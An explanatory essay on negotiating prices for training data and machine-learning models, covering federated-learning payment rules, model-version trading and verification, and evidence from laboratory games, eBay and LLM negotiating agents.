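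### Joint training without sharing records

In *vertical federated learning*, two organisations with different information about the same people train a model together, but each keeps its own records. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) gives the example of a bank and an online shop in the same city, where most residents are customers of both. The bank knows what they earn and spend, the shop knows what they browse and buy, and a model that predicts purchases could use both kinds of information.

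The two sides exchange intermediate results instead of raw data. The survey *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes one method for models built from decision trees. The company that contributes features sorts the customers by each feature and sends only their partly scrambled order. The other company uses this order to find the best rules for dividing customers into groups. Stronger privacy protection can make the model slightly less accurate.

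Cui and colleagues observe that commercial projects of this kind usually involve one buyer, which has the outcomes to be predicted, and one seller, which contributes features. The seller normally names a single price for all its features before any training. The buyer may pay for features that don't help, and the seller may set the price too high or too low because it doesn't know how the buyer will use them.

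### The payment rule

The performance gain, ΔG, is the relative improvement over the model the buyer could train alone. If the bank's own model is right 80% of the time and the joint model is right 84% of the time, ΔG is 0.05.

The buyer quotes a base payment P_0, a rate p per unit of gain and a maximum payment P_h. The seller answers with a *bundle*, meaning a selection of its features. The two train a model on it, and if they make a deal, the seller receives

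min{max{P_0, P_0 + pΔG}, P_h}.

Suppose the bank quotes a base payment of 50, a rate of 2,000 and a maximum of 150. A gain of 0.03 earns the shop 50 + 60 = 110, and a gain of 0.05 earns it 150. A gain of 0.08 would earn it 210 without the maximum, but the shop gets 150. If its features make the model worse, it gets 50.

The shop therefore has no reason to supply features that raise the gain above 0.05. Cui and colleagues assume that it picks the bundle whose gain is closest to (P_h − P_0) / p without exceeding it. Their equilibrium condition is

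(P_h − P_0) / p = ΔG,

so the payment reaches its maximum exactly at the gain the buyer receives. A higher maximum would change nothing, since the buyer could lower it and still get the same bundle for the same payment. But the condition does not determine the price. A base payment of 50 with a rate of 1,000 and a maximum of 100 also satisfies it for a gain of 0.05, and costs the bank 50 less.

The seller's reserve prices rule out such cheap quotes. For each bundle, the seller privately sets the lowest base payment and the lowest rate it will accept. Suppose the shop has three bundles, and a gain of 0.01 is worth 50 to the bank.

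| Bundle | ΔG | Lowest base payment | Lowest rate | Reserve price | Value to the bank | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 20 | 1,000 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 45 | 1,800 | 135 | 250 | 115 |
| Large | 0.08 | 80 | 3,000 | 320 | 400 | 80 |

The bank wants a gain of 0.05 and opens with a base payment of 40, a rate of 1,500 and a maximum of 115. The shop offers only the small bundle at these terms, which gives a gain of 0.02. The bank then raises its quote to a base payment of 50, a rate of 2,000 and a maximum of 150. The shop offers the medium bundle, and they agree on a payment of 150.

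### When the talks stop

If both sides know in advance what gain each bundle produces, the rules are as follows:

- The seller ends the talks without a deal if the quote is below its reserve prices for every bundle.
- If the seller's chosen bundle comes within a small tolerance of the buyer's target gain, the two have a deal. Otherwise the seller offers the closest bundle it can, and they train on it.
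- The buyer ends the talks without a deal if the gain is too small to cover the payment. With u for the value of a unit of gain, this happens below P_0 / (u − p), which is 50 / 3,000 = 0.017 for the bank's second quote.
- The buyer accepts and pays if the gain is within its own tolerance of the target. If the gain is lower but still profitable, it makes a new quote.

The buyer's right to walk out discourages the seller from offering weak bundles while waiting for a better quote. The seller's first rule penalizes a cautious buyer. If the bank opened with a base payment of 15, the talks would end at once, even though a surplus of 115 was available.

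Extra rounds also cost money for computing and any third-party fees. Cui and colleagues subtract these costs from each side's final gain, so a party may settle early. Suppose the shop offers a bundle with a gain of 0.045. The bank would make 225 − 140 = 85 by accepting, and could make at most 100 in the next round. It should accept if another round would cost it 15 or more.

### A procedure that favours the buyer

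In Rubinstein's game, a seller that refuses an offer can propose its own price. Here only the buyer proposes prices, and the seller can respond with a different bundle but cannot ask for more money. Delay costs are sums of money, as in Rubinstein's fixed-cost case, but they affect only how long the parties bargain. They give the seller no leverage because it cannot counter with a price of its own.

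The shop's only protection is therefore its reserve prices. If the bank knew them, it would quote 45, 1,800 and 135 and keep the whole surplus of 115. Under alternating offers with very short rounds, the shop and the bank would agree on 192.50 if they were equally patient. The shop could protect itself by overstating its reserve prices, but it would risk losing the sale.

Letting only sellers set prices creates the opposite bias. In *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) let sellers post prices based on estimates of how much their data would improve each buyer's model. They prove that a seller's best price is always the most that one of the buyers is willing to pay, which is either the data's value to that buyer or the buyer's remaining budget, whichever is smaller. That buyer gains nothing from the purchase unless its budget sets the limit.

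### Tests on three datasets

Cui and colleagues tested their scheme on three public datasets. *Titanic* is used to predict which of 891 passengers survived, *Credit* which of 30,000 card holders in Taiwan would default, and *Adult* which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They split each dataset's features between a simulated buyer and seller and ran each negotiation 100 times. When both sides knew the gains, the buyer earned more under the scheme than by raising its quotes arbitrarily. Negotiations usually failed if the seller picked bundles at random.

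The results also show how little of the surplus the seller gets. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the figures for Titanic imply that the features were worth about 173 to the buyer. It paid 2.92, and the seller's reserve price was about 2.85. An equal split would have led to a price of about 88. (Some row labels in the published results seem to be shifted. These figures use the order that fits the payment rule.)

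In practice, neither side is likely to know the gains before training. Cui and colleagues therefore have the seller train a small neural network to predict the gain from each bundle, and the buyer train one to predict the gain from each quote. The table shows the buyer's average profit.

| Joint model | Dataset | Known gains | Unknown gains | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Titanic | 170.01 | 117.81 | −31% |
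| Random forest | Credit | 4.06 | 2.03 | −50% |
| Random forest | Adult | 0.63 | 0.33 | −48% |
| Neural network | Titanic | 210.23 | 144.46 | −31% |
| Neural network | Credit | 14.72 | 7.41 | −50% |
| Neural network | Adult | 1.50 | 1.36 | −9% |

With unknown gains, the buyer lost between 31% and 50% of its profit in five of the six cases. Cui and colleagues call the results "comparable" to those with known gains in most cases, because the numbers are of a reasonable size, but only the last row fits that description. For Titanic with a random forest, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.05 to 46.70, although they call the variation relatively low. No negotiation seems to have failed, since they recorded a failure as an infinite loss and no average is infinite.

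The seller's results are harder to judge. The rule never pays less than the base payment, but for Credit with a random forest and unknown gains, the average payment was 0.64 and the average base payment was 1.41. The results for Adult have the same problem, so at least some of the published payment figures must be wrong or measure something else.

### The cost of finding out

The two prediction networks can learn only from the negotiation, so the first 100 rounds are exploratory. The companies train a joint model in each of these rounds, and neither side can end the talks. Prediction errors fell quickly in the first 20 to 30 rounds, and Cui and colleagues judged the predictions good enough for real bargaining after about 100.

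A hundred training runs may be practical for a small random forest but not for a large model. Cui and colleagues tested delay costs separately, with known gains. The lowest constant cost they tried for the Adult dataset was 0.01 per round for each side. At that rate, 100 exploratory rounds would cost the buyer 1, three times the 0.33 it earned with unknown gains. When they raised the cost to 0.1 per round, the two sides settled in the first round, and the performance gain fell from 2.9% to 2.1%.

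Some methods estimate the gain with less work. In *Game of Privacy* (2022), each company contributes a small "deposit" of data, which the scheme uses to predict the performance of larger contributions before it simulates the bargaining. *Privacy-Preserving Feature Valuation in Vertical Federated Learning Using Shapley-CMI and PSI Permutation*, by Laskurain, Aguirre-Ortuzar and Zurutuza, describes a method that needs no trained model. It measures how much a feature reveals about the outcome beyond what the other features show. Neither estimate guarantees how the final model will perform, but either could help the buyer choose a sensible first quote.

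Once the companies have trained the model, they also need the buyer to report its gain honestly. The buyer holds the outcomes, so it can understate the gain. If the bank reports 0.03 instead of 0.05, it pays 110 instead of 150. Cui and colleagues assume honest reports, acknowledge that their scheme doesn't enforce them, and suggest that a trusted third party do the evaluation.

The terms of payment can also reduce the bank's temptation to misreport the gain. With a base payment of 100 and a rate of 1,000, the bank would still pay the shop 150 for a gain of 0.05, but the same false report would save it only 20. The drawback is that the shop would get 100 even if its features were useless.

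### Choosing between versions of a model

A company can also sell a model it has already trained, often in several versions. *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (2018) proposes making these versions by adding different amounts of random noise to the best model, and buyers choose from a posted price curve. If the buyer and seller negotiate instead, each offer can name both a version and a price. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) analyses alternating offers that settle several issues as a package, but its game has a known last round.

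Suppose the lift company has trained two models on its fault records. Version A is worth 800 to the buyer and has a reserve price of 300, mostly because it would help the buyer compete with the lift company. Version B is less accurate and poses little competitive threat, so it is worth 600 to the buyer and has a reserve price of 50. The surplus is 500 for A and 550 for B, so the companies trade B, even though A is worth more to the buyer.

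To see why, suppose the seller asks for 657.14 for version A, which would be the equilibrium price if A were the only version. The buyer would gain 142.86 and the seller 357.14. If the seller offered B at 457.14 instead, the buyer would gain just as much and the seller would gain 407.14. Whoever makes an offer has to leave the other side a certain gain and keeps the rest, so it always does best to propose the version with the largest surplus. With the running discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 and the seller making the first offer, the price is

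50 + 550 × 0.2 / 0.28 = 442.86.

If the buyer makes the first offer, the price is 403.57. At 442.86, the seller gains 392.86 and the buyer gains 157.14, so both do better than they would with A at 657.14. A seller that compared only prices would choose A and gain less.

This result requires both sides to know the value and reserve price of every version. If the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values accuracy, it may offer a weak version at a low price to sort buyers, much as it used delay in the screening example.

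### What researchers have tried for trained models

No published work seems to apply Rubinstein's alternating offers to the sale of trained models. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that, even for data, researchers had only begun to use bargaining theory.

The closest work is *Train 'n Trade* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2023), which lets companies trade *parameters*, the numbers a model learns during training. A broker merges the seller's parameters into the buyer's model, tests the result and privately tells the buyer how much it would gain. If the buyer is interested, the broker sets the price by Nash's solution. When only one company sells, this price is the midpoint between the lowest price the seller would accept and the buyer's value.

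Huang and colleagues set the seller's lowest price not at its cost but at the price that would earn it the most on average if it had to post a single price without knowing the buyer's value. If that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the lowest price is 50, and a buyer with a value of 80 pays the midpoint, 65. If the lowest price were the seller's cost instead, and an extra copy cost nothing, the same buyer would pay 40. Patience doesn't affect the price, because the broker computes it and nobody loses anything by waiting.

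### When the seller can deliver a worse model

A buyer may also receive a worse model than it ordered. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that posts prices for several versions of a model and then decides which one to deliver. The buyer can test the model on its own data before paying, but testing costs money and may give a misleading result.

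In one of their examples, a poor model is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, while a good one is worth 1,000 and costs 10. The buyer orders the poor model even though testing is almost free. If it ordered the good one, the seller could deliver the poor one instead. Even if a test revealed the swap, the buyer couldn't credibly threaten to reject the model, because paying 10 for something worth 11 is better than no deal. Li and colleagues call this a trading trap. The buyer can escape it only if the good model costs more than 11.

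A negotiated price can create the same trap. If the buyer has agreed to pay 442.86 for version B and the seller delivers a version worth 500, the buyer is still better off accepting. A more patient buyer negotiates a lower price, which makes this easier. This assumes that the buyer must pay the agreed price or walk away. A contract that reduces the payment after a poor test result, as Cui and colleagues' payment rule does, would make the substitution less profitable.

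If the price is high enough for rejection to be credible, the seller cheats some of the time and the buyer tests some of the time. Li and colleagues trained five image-recognition models on 10,000 to 50,000 pictures and assumed a cost and a value for each. The weakest costs the seller 100 and is worth 120 to the buyer, and the second weakest costs 200 and is worth 244. If the buyer orders the second weakest for 220 and a perfectly accurate test costs 5, their formulas imply that the seller delivers the weakest model 5% of the time and the buyer tests 83% of the time.

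At these rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. A test saves the buyer 100 if the seller has cheated, so it saves 5 on average, which is also what it costs. Cheating earns the seller 120 if the buyer doesn't test, which happens one time in six, so it earns 20 on average, the same as honest delivery. The buyer's expected gain is 17.80, compared with 24 if it could trust the seller. The seller also loses, because the highest price the buyer would accept falls from 244 to 238.78. Better tests reduce these losses. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a free test with about 300 examples gave the buyer nearly the same payoff as knowing the quality.

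The most accurate version of a model is often not the one to trade, because a less accurate version can have a larger surplus. Among the same five models, under one set of values, the second weakest has the largest surplus, 44. Under another set, which gives more weight to high accuracy, the middle version is worth 435 and costs 300, for a surplus of 135, while the most accurate is worth 560 but costs 500, for a surplus of 60. With the discount factors used throughout and the seller making the first offer, the second weakest version would sell for 231.43 under the first set of values, and the middle version for 396.43 under the second.

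### A joint market for data and models

*TripleWin* (Ren, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sets the prices of data and models together. A model's price is its overhead cost plus the payments for its training data and a profit margin on those payments. The payments to data sellers rise with the model's price, and each seller's share of the increase depends on its Shapley value. The market recalculates both sets of prices until they stop changing. Ren and colleagues prove that this process reaches the same prices from any starting point.

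Suppose a model has an overhead of 3, its data sellers have basic costs of 1 in total, the margin is 10%, and the scheme counts 60% of the model's price as revenue to pass back towards the data. The price is then

(3 + 1.1 × 1) / (1 − 0.6) = 10.25.

If the scheme counts 80% instead, the price doubles to 20.50. The model's value to the buyer isn't in the formula and determines only whether the buyer accepts the final price, so a buyer that values the model at 25 pays the same as one that values it at 100. Under alternating offers with equal patience, very short rounds and a reserve price of 4, these buyers would pay 14.50 and 52. The final prices don't depend on the opening bids, although Ren and colleagues say that stronger bids should raise data sellers' pay.

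In simulated markets, 98% of possible sales went through, compared with between 10% and 89% under six other schemes. Much of this success is due to the settings, because buyers' values ranged from 25 to 100 while the average price was only 14.46. The scheme was also the best at paying data sellers in line with their Shapley values, but buyers still received 63% of the total gain, model producers 29% and data sellers 8%.

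## Checking the predictions against people and AI agents

The simulated markets in the last three sections can't show whether Rubinstein's model describes real negotiations, because the researchers programmed the buyers and sellers to follow fixed rules. A test needs negotiators who choose their own offers. The model makes four predictions that such a test could contradict:

- The two sides agree on the first offer.
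- The more patient side gets the larger share.
- Making the first offer brings a small advantage.
- A weak outside option doesn't change the price.

No published experiment seems to test these predictions on sales of training data. The evidence comes from laboratory games, online sales of consumer goods and negotiations between language models.

### People in the laboratory

Early experiments gave Rubinstein's theory little support. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, compared the theory with the prediction that people split a sum equally. Neither the theory nor equal splitting explained the participants' behavior, although most first movers within each game made the same offer. *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* reports that laboratory studies of sequential bargaining had found no effect of discount factors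 or the number of rounds.

In games with a known last round, the prediction depends on backward induction. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, consider the evidence firmly against the idea that people reason this way. They argue that Rubinstein's game is different because its equilibrium prices are the same in every round. People may find these prices by trial and error if they expect the next negotiation to resemble the last one and respond as well as they can. Two earlier experiments with equally patient players, one on outside options, favoured Rubinstein's theory over more traditional accounts of bargaining.

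*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson, 2005) reports the main test with unequal patience. The players had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, as in the lift-records sale, and a coin toss in every round decided who would propose. Each unit of money for player II cost player I two units, so the players could agree, for example, on 8 for player I and 2 for player II, or on 4 each. The model predicts 8 and 2 if player I is more patient, and 4 each if player II is.

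Participants first played eight practice games against a computer that tried to accustom them to one of these two outcomes. They then played 16 games against other people, with a new opponent each time. The results depended on where they started:

- One group practised on 8 and 2 when the model predicted 4 each. Its agreements moved steadily towards the prediction.
- Another group practised on 4 each when the model predicted 8 and 2. Its agreements moved very little, if at all.
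- A third group practised on 8 and 2, which was also the prediction. The practice games had only persuaded its members that player I should get a little over 7, and they stayed at about 7 and 2.5.

In the remaining group, the practice outcome and the prediction were both 4 each, so its results reveal little about patience.

Patience did matter, because two groups that practised on 8 and 2 differed only in their discount factors, and only one moved towards 4 each. But people moved readily towards an equal outcome and hardly at all away from one, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the patience effect than for its size.

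Opening offers reflected the proposer's advantage in every group. A model in which players respond as well as they can to recent agreements predicted fairly well whether an opening offer would be above or below the previous agreement. To explain the size of the difference, the researchers had to add to the model a bias towards refusing unequal offers. They conclude that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome.

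Binmore and Swierzbinski show how a stubborn minority of players could produce such results. In their model, half of the players begin by insisting on a division they consider fair. Most of them may drop this demand after a refusal, but a tenth of them never do. Depending on how quickly the other players adapt, everybody may settle on the fair division, or only one side may propose it. The model reproduces the general pattern of the data, but Binmore and Swierzbinski chose its settings after seeing the results and did not fit it statistically.

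How much fairness matters to a data seller depends on what buyers do after refusing a price. Suppose the seller of the lift records can open at the equilibrium price of 657.14, which some buyers refuse as unfair, or at an equal split of 550, which every buyer accepts. If the buyers who refuse offer 550 a month later and the seller accepts, the higher opening price is still better for the seller unless more than 81% of buyers refuse it. If they leave for good, it is better only if fewer than 30% refuse.

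In most laboratory bargaining games, delay shrinks the sum of money by a fixed percentage. *Bargaining and Time Preferences* (2020) describes an experiment in which people have to wait for their money instead. They bargain in a single session, but each disagreement postpones the payment by a week or a month. A later version of the study found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power. It also found that people object more to a delay that starts today than to an equally long delay that starts later, which is inconsistent with a constant discount factor.

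### Millions of offers on eBay

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers a year of eBay listings in which sellers named a price and invited offers. The buyer and seller could then each make up to three offers, and each offer lapsed after 48 hours. Of the 88.4 million listings, 25.4 million led to a negotiation.

Only 33% of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, with the seller accepting the buyer's first offer. In another 25%, the seller declined and the buyer gave up, and in the remaining 42% at least one more offer followed. About 55% of all negotiations ended without a deal. In the version of the study published in 2020, Backus and colleagues describe the immediate agreements as consistent with models in which both sides know everything. Hidden price limits are the most likely explanation for most of the rest.

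To measure patience, Backus and colleagues looked at which buyers later chose the slowest delivery when faster delivery cost more. For used goods, these buyers paid less than others, by 7.2% of the item's usual price, or 5.7% after adjusting for both sides' bargaining experience. Rubinstein's model predicts that more patient buyers pay less, but this measure explains only about 0.05% of the variation in prices. A thrifty buyer might also haggle harder and choose cheap delivery without being more patient.

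For new goods, patient buyers did not pay significantly less. The outside-option principle may explain this, because a buyer can usually get the same new item elsewhere at a known price. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for used goods.

The study can't measure the advantage of making the first offer, because the seller always opens with the listed price. It does show a habit of splitting the difference, which Rubinstein's model doesn't predict. About 7% of offers were almost exactly halfway between the two previous ones, and the other side was 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to accept such an offer than its size alone would suggest. People were more likely to accept the midpoint than an offer that was slightly better for them.

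*Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues) reports the same habit in seven settings, including insurance claims, housing and talks on trade tariffs. The parties split the difference between their offers, which is not the same as splitting the surplus. If the seller of the lift records asks for 900 and the buyer offers 400, the midpoint is 650. If the seller asks for 1,000 instead, the midpoint rises to 700, although neither side's limits have changed. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, the buyer would refuse either request.

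Negotiations were more likely to fail when the seller conceded little. Among those that ended with the seller's answer to the buyer's second offer, sellers had lowered their price by an average of $13.37 per offer in the successful negotiations and $5.64 in the failed ones. Buyers had conceded more in the failed negotiations. However, the failed negotiations involved more expensive items, so the sellers' small concessions may not have been the only cause.

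Consumer goods are an imperfect guide to data licences. A used camera can be sold only once, whereas a data seller can license the same records to a second customer. A camera buyer also has a fairly good idea of what the camera is worth, and the parties discuss only the price. The average listed price was $95, and Backus and colleagues found more back-and-forth over expensive items, which suggests that each offer takes a fixed effort that is not worthwhile for small sums. Talks over licences worth millions should therefore last longer than the eBay figures suggest, even if the parties are equally well informed.

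### Language models with a stated discount factor

Companies have begun to let AI agents negotiate purchases. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google and three Qwen models from Alibaba. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The agents alternated offers for at most ten rounds, and in most experiments their instructions included both discount factors.

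In the core experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu calculated for this game. After that deduction, they kept 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium. The strongest models took longer than the weakest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75.

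More patient bargainers got a larger share of the surplus, as the model predicts, but the effect was much smaller than the equilibrium implies. The table shows the buyer's share.

| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Equilibrium | Same model on both sides | Top models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% | 46.1% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% | 80.6% |

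The equilibrium share rises by 78 percentage points between the two rows, while the actual share rises by 31 to 35. Like the people in the laboratory, the agents stayed closer to an equal split than the theory predicts. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares, but all the factors they varied explain only 15% of the total variation, so patience explains about 14% of the total.

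Buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did, a difference of only 1.3 points. Rubinstein's formula would give an average difference of about 8 points for the same discount factors if both sides had known the demand. The experiment doesn't test outside options, since Liang and Xu set them to zero.

An agent's discount factor is a number in its instructions, so a company can give its agent a factor different from its own. Seeming patient should help a party, but when the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their instructions gave a lower one, probably because they then settled sooner. As sellers, all nine did best on average with 0.9. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if their instructions said 0.9.

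The choice of model also changed the price. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Every model faced the same discount factors, so patience doesn't explain these differences. Some weaker models also agreed to deals that lost money for one side, in 36% of negotiations with GPT-4o-mini and 20% with Qwen2.5-14B, but the top model from each company never did. Liang and Xu expect such figures to change as companies update their models.

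### Language models without a cost of delay

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, gave each side a secret limit and no discount factor. Five models (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. In a third of these, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the correct outcome was no trade.

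The most successful model, o3, opened at about three times its reserve price as a seller, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. With this strategy it captured 77% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the deals in which a surplus existed. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded the fastest and did worst on both measures, with 24% of the surplus and 86% of the deals. Conceding quickly therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more deals.

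The results compare only five models, and they may partly reflect which model best followed the instructions, which recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions. They are still hard to reconcile with Rubinstein's equilibrium, in which an excessive opening offer only causes delay. They make more sense when the limits are secret, because the other side may then take a high opening price as a sign of a high reserve price.

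Bergemann and colleagues use "patience" to mean the number of rounds before talks end. Gemini-2.5-Pro negotiated for longer than Gemini-2.5-Flash and got more of the surplus. But a tough negotiator will usually have longer talks however much it loses by waiting, so this doesn't test Rubinstein's prediction. The advantage of making the first offer is also uncertain, because the seller always made it.

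In the cases without a surplus, when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own reserve price 11.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so 9.5% of the time. A company that lets an agent sell its data should therefore have ordinary software reject any price below the reserve price.

An agent with several possible buyers can also choose the wrong one. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a seller divide a limited number of messages among buyers with secret budgets. Leading models tended to focus on the buyer with the highest early bid without finding out whether another could pay more. Training that rewarded the seller's profit reduced this problem. For data sellers, the mistake matters most when they offer a single exclusive licence.

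### Negotiation systems for data markets

Researchers have also built automated negotiation into data marketplaces, but mostly to test whether it works better than fixed prices. In *UxV-DPN*, Baghcheband, Soares and Reis (2025) simulated five agents that trained simple classification models on 48 public datasets and traded data with each other. Compared with paying the asking price whenever they could afford it, negotiating gave buyers more than 80% of the accuracy at nearly half the price.

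The negotiation consists of one asking price and at most one counteroffer. The buyer calculates its own price from the data's value, its model's performance and its remaining budget. If the asking price is no higher than the buyer's price, the buyer accepts. If it is more than 25% higher, the buyer leaves. Otherwise, the buyer offers its own price, and the seller accepts if that offer is less than 25% below the asking price.

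With these limits, the seller never refuses a counteroffer. A buyer whose price is 100 makes a counteroffer of 100 only when the asking price is between 100 and 125, so the counteroffer is at most 20% below the asking price. Every sale therefore takes place at the lower of the asking price and the buyer's price, which helps explain why buyers paid so little.

The rule for asking prices also conflicts with the usual effect of impatience. In Rubinstein's model, a seller short of cash would normally be less patient and accept a lower price. Under this rule, an agent that has spent half its budget asks about 500 times as much for the same data as one that has spent nothing. The simulation shows how these rules affect accuracy and spending, but no part of it depends on how much either side loses from a delay.

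In *A Game Theory Approach for Negotiating in Data Marketplaces*, Gheisari, Salas and colleagues (2026) let automated agents negotiate price, format, privacy and terms of use together. Their method reaches agreement more often than take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the results are fairer. Negotiating several terms at once suits data licences, but it makes the effect of patience harder to measure, because an impatient buyer might accept stricter terms of use instead of paying a higher price.

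In *Sharing Personal Data via Incentive-based Negotiation* (Kuru, Aydogan and colleagues, 2025), people negotiated with software agents representing companies over which personal data to share, with whom, for how long and in return for what. Beforehand, the researchers asked participants how sensitive they considered different kinds of data, including combinations such as a neighbourhood and an email address. The preferences the researchers inferred closely matched the ratings that participants later gave to offers.

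Kuru and colleagues also measured how often the two sides agreed, how much each side gained and how many exchanges they needed. These results are better evidence of how people behave than simulated results are, and the method for measuring preferences could help estimate a seller's reserve price when the data is personal. But none of these measures shows whether a more patient party gets a better price.

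### What a pricing team should record

A company that regularly sells data could test the model on its own negotiations. Before the first offer, it should write down its estimates of the buyer's value, its own reserve price and how fast each side loses by waiting. If it estimates patience only after the deal, it will be tempted to conclude that whoever got the better price was more patient.

| What to record | What it helps to test |
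|---|---|
| Every offer, including who made it and any change in terms | Whether opening brings an advantage, and whether prices follow the midpoint of earlier offers |
| The time of every offer and reply | How often the parties agree at once, and how long a round lasts |
| Each side's deadlines, financing costs and other losses from delay | Whether the more patient side gets a larger share |
| Each side's best alternative, its value and whether using it would end the talks | Whether weak outside options leave the price unchanged |
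| The reason for every failure | Whether the parties had no surplus, misjudged each other's limits or lost the deal to an outside event |

The team should log failed talks as carefully as successful ones. If it keeps only signed contracts, agreement will look easier than it is, and the team won't see which opening prices drove buyers away. For each failure, it should record each side's last offer and, if possible, what the buyer did instead. A buyer that bought a substitute had a better outside option than the seller thought, while one that cancelled its project may never have valued the data highly enough to make a deal.

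Some predictions take far more deals to test than others. Suppose the seller's share typically varies by about 20 percentage points from deal to deal for unrelated reasons. In the lift-records example, making the first offer raises the seller's share by 7 points, and a team would need roughly 250 deals, half opened by each side, for a good chance of detecting this. Reversing the two sides' patience changes the share by 36 points, which the team could detect with about a dozen deals. If the real effect of patience is only 40% as large, as it was for the language models, the team would need about 60 deals.

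Prices can also match the formula by chance. If the seller asks for 880 and the buyer offers 400, splitting the difference gives 640, almost exactly the short-round price of 639.64. The team should therefore compare deals with different opening offers but similar estimated limits and patience. If higher asking prices led to higher final prices, the parties were probably splitting the difference or inferring each other's limits from the offers.

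If an AI agent negotiates for either side, the log should also include the model's version, its full instructions and any discount factor those instructions give. Otherwise, the team could mistake the effect of a software update for a change in the buyer's patience.
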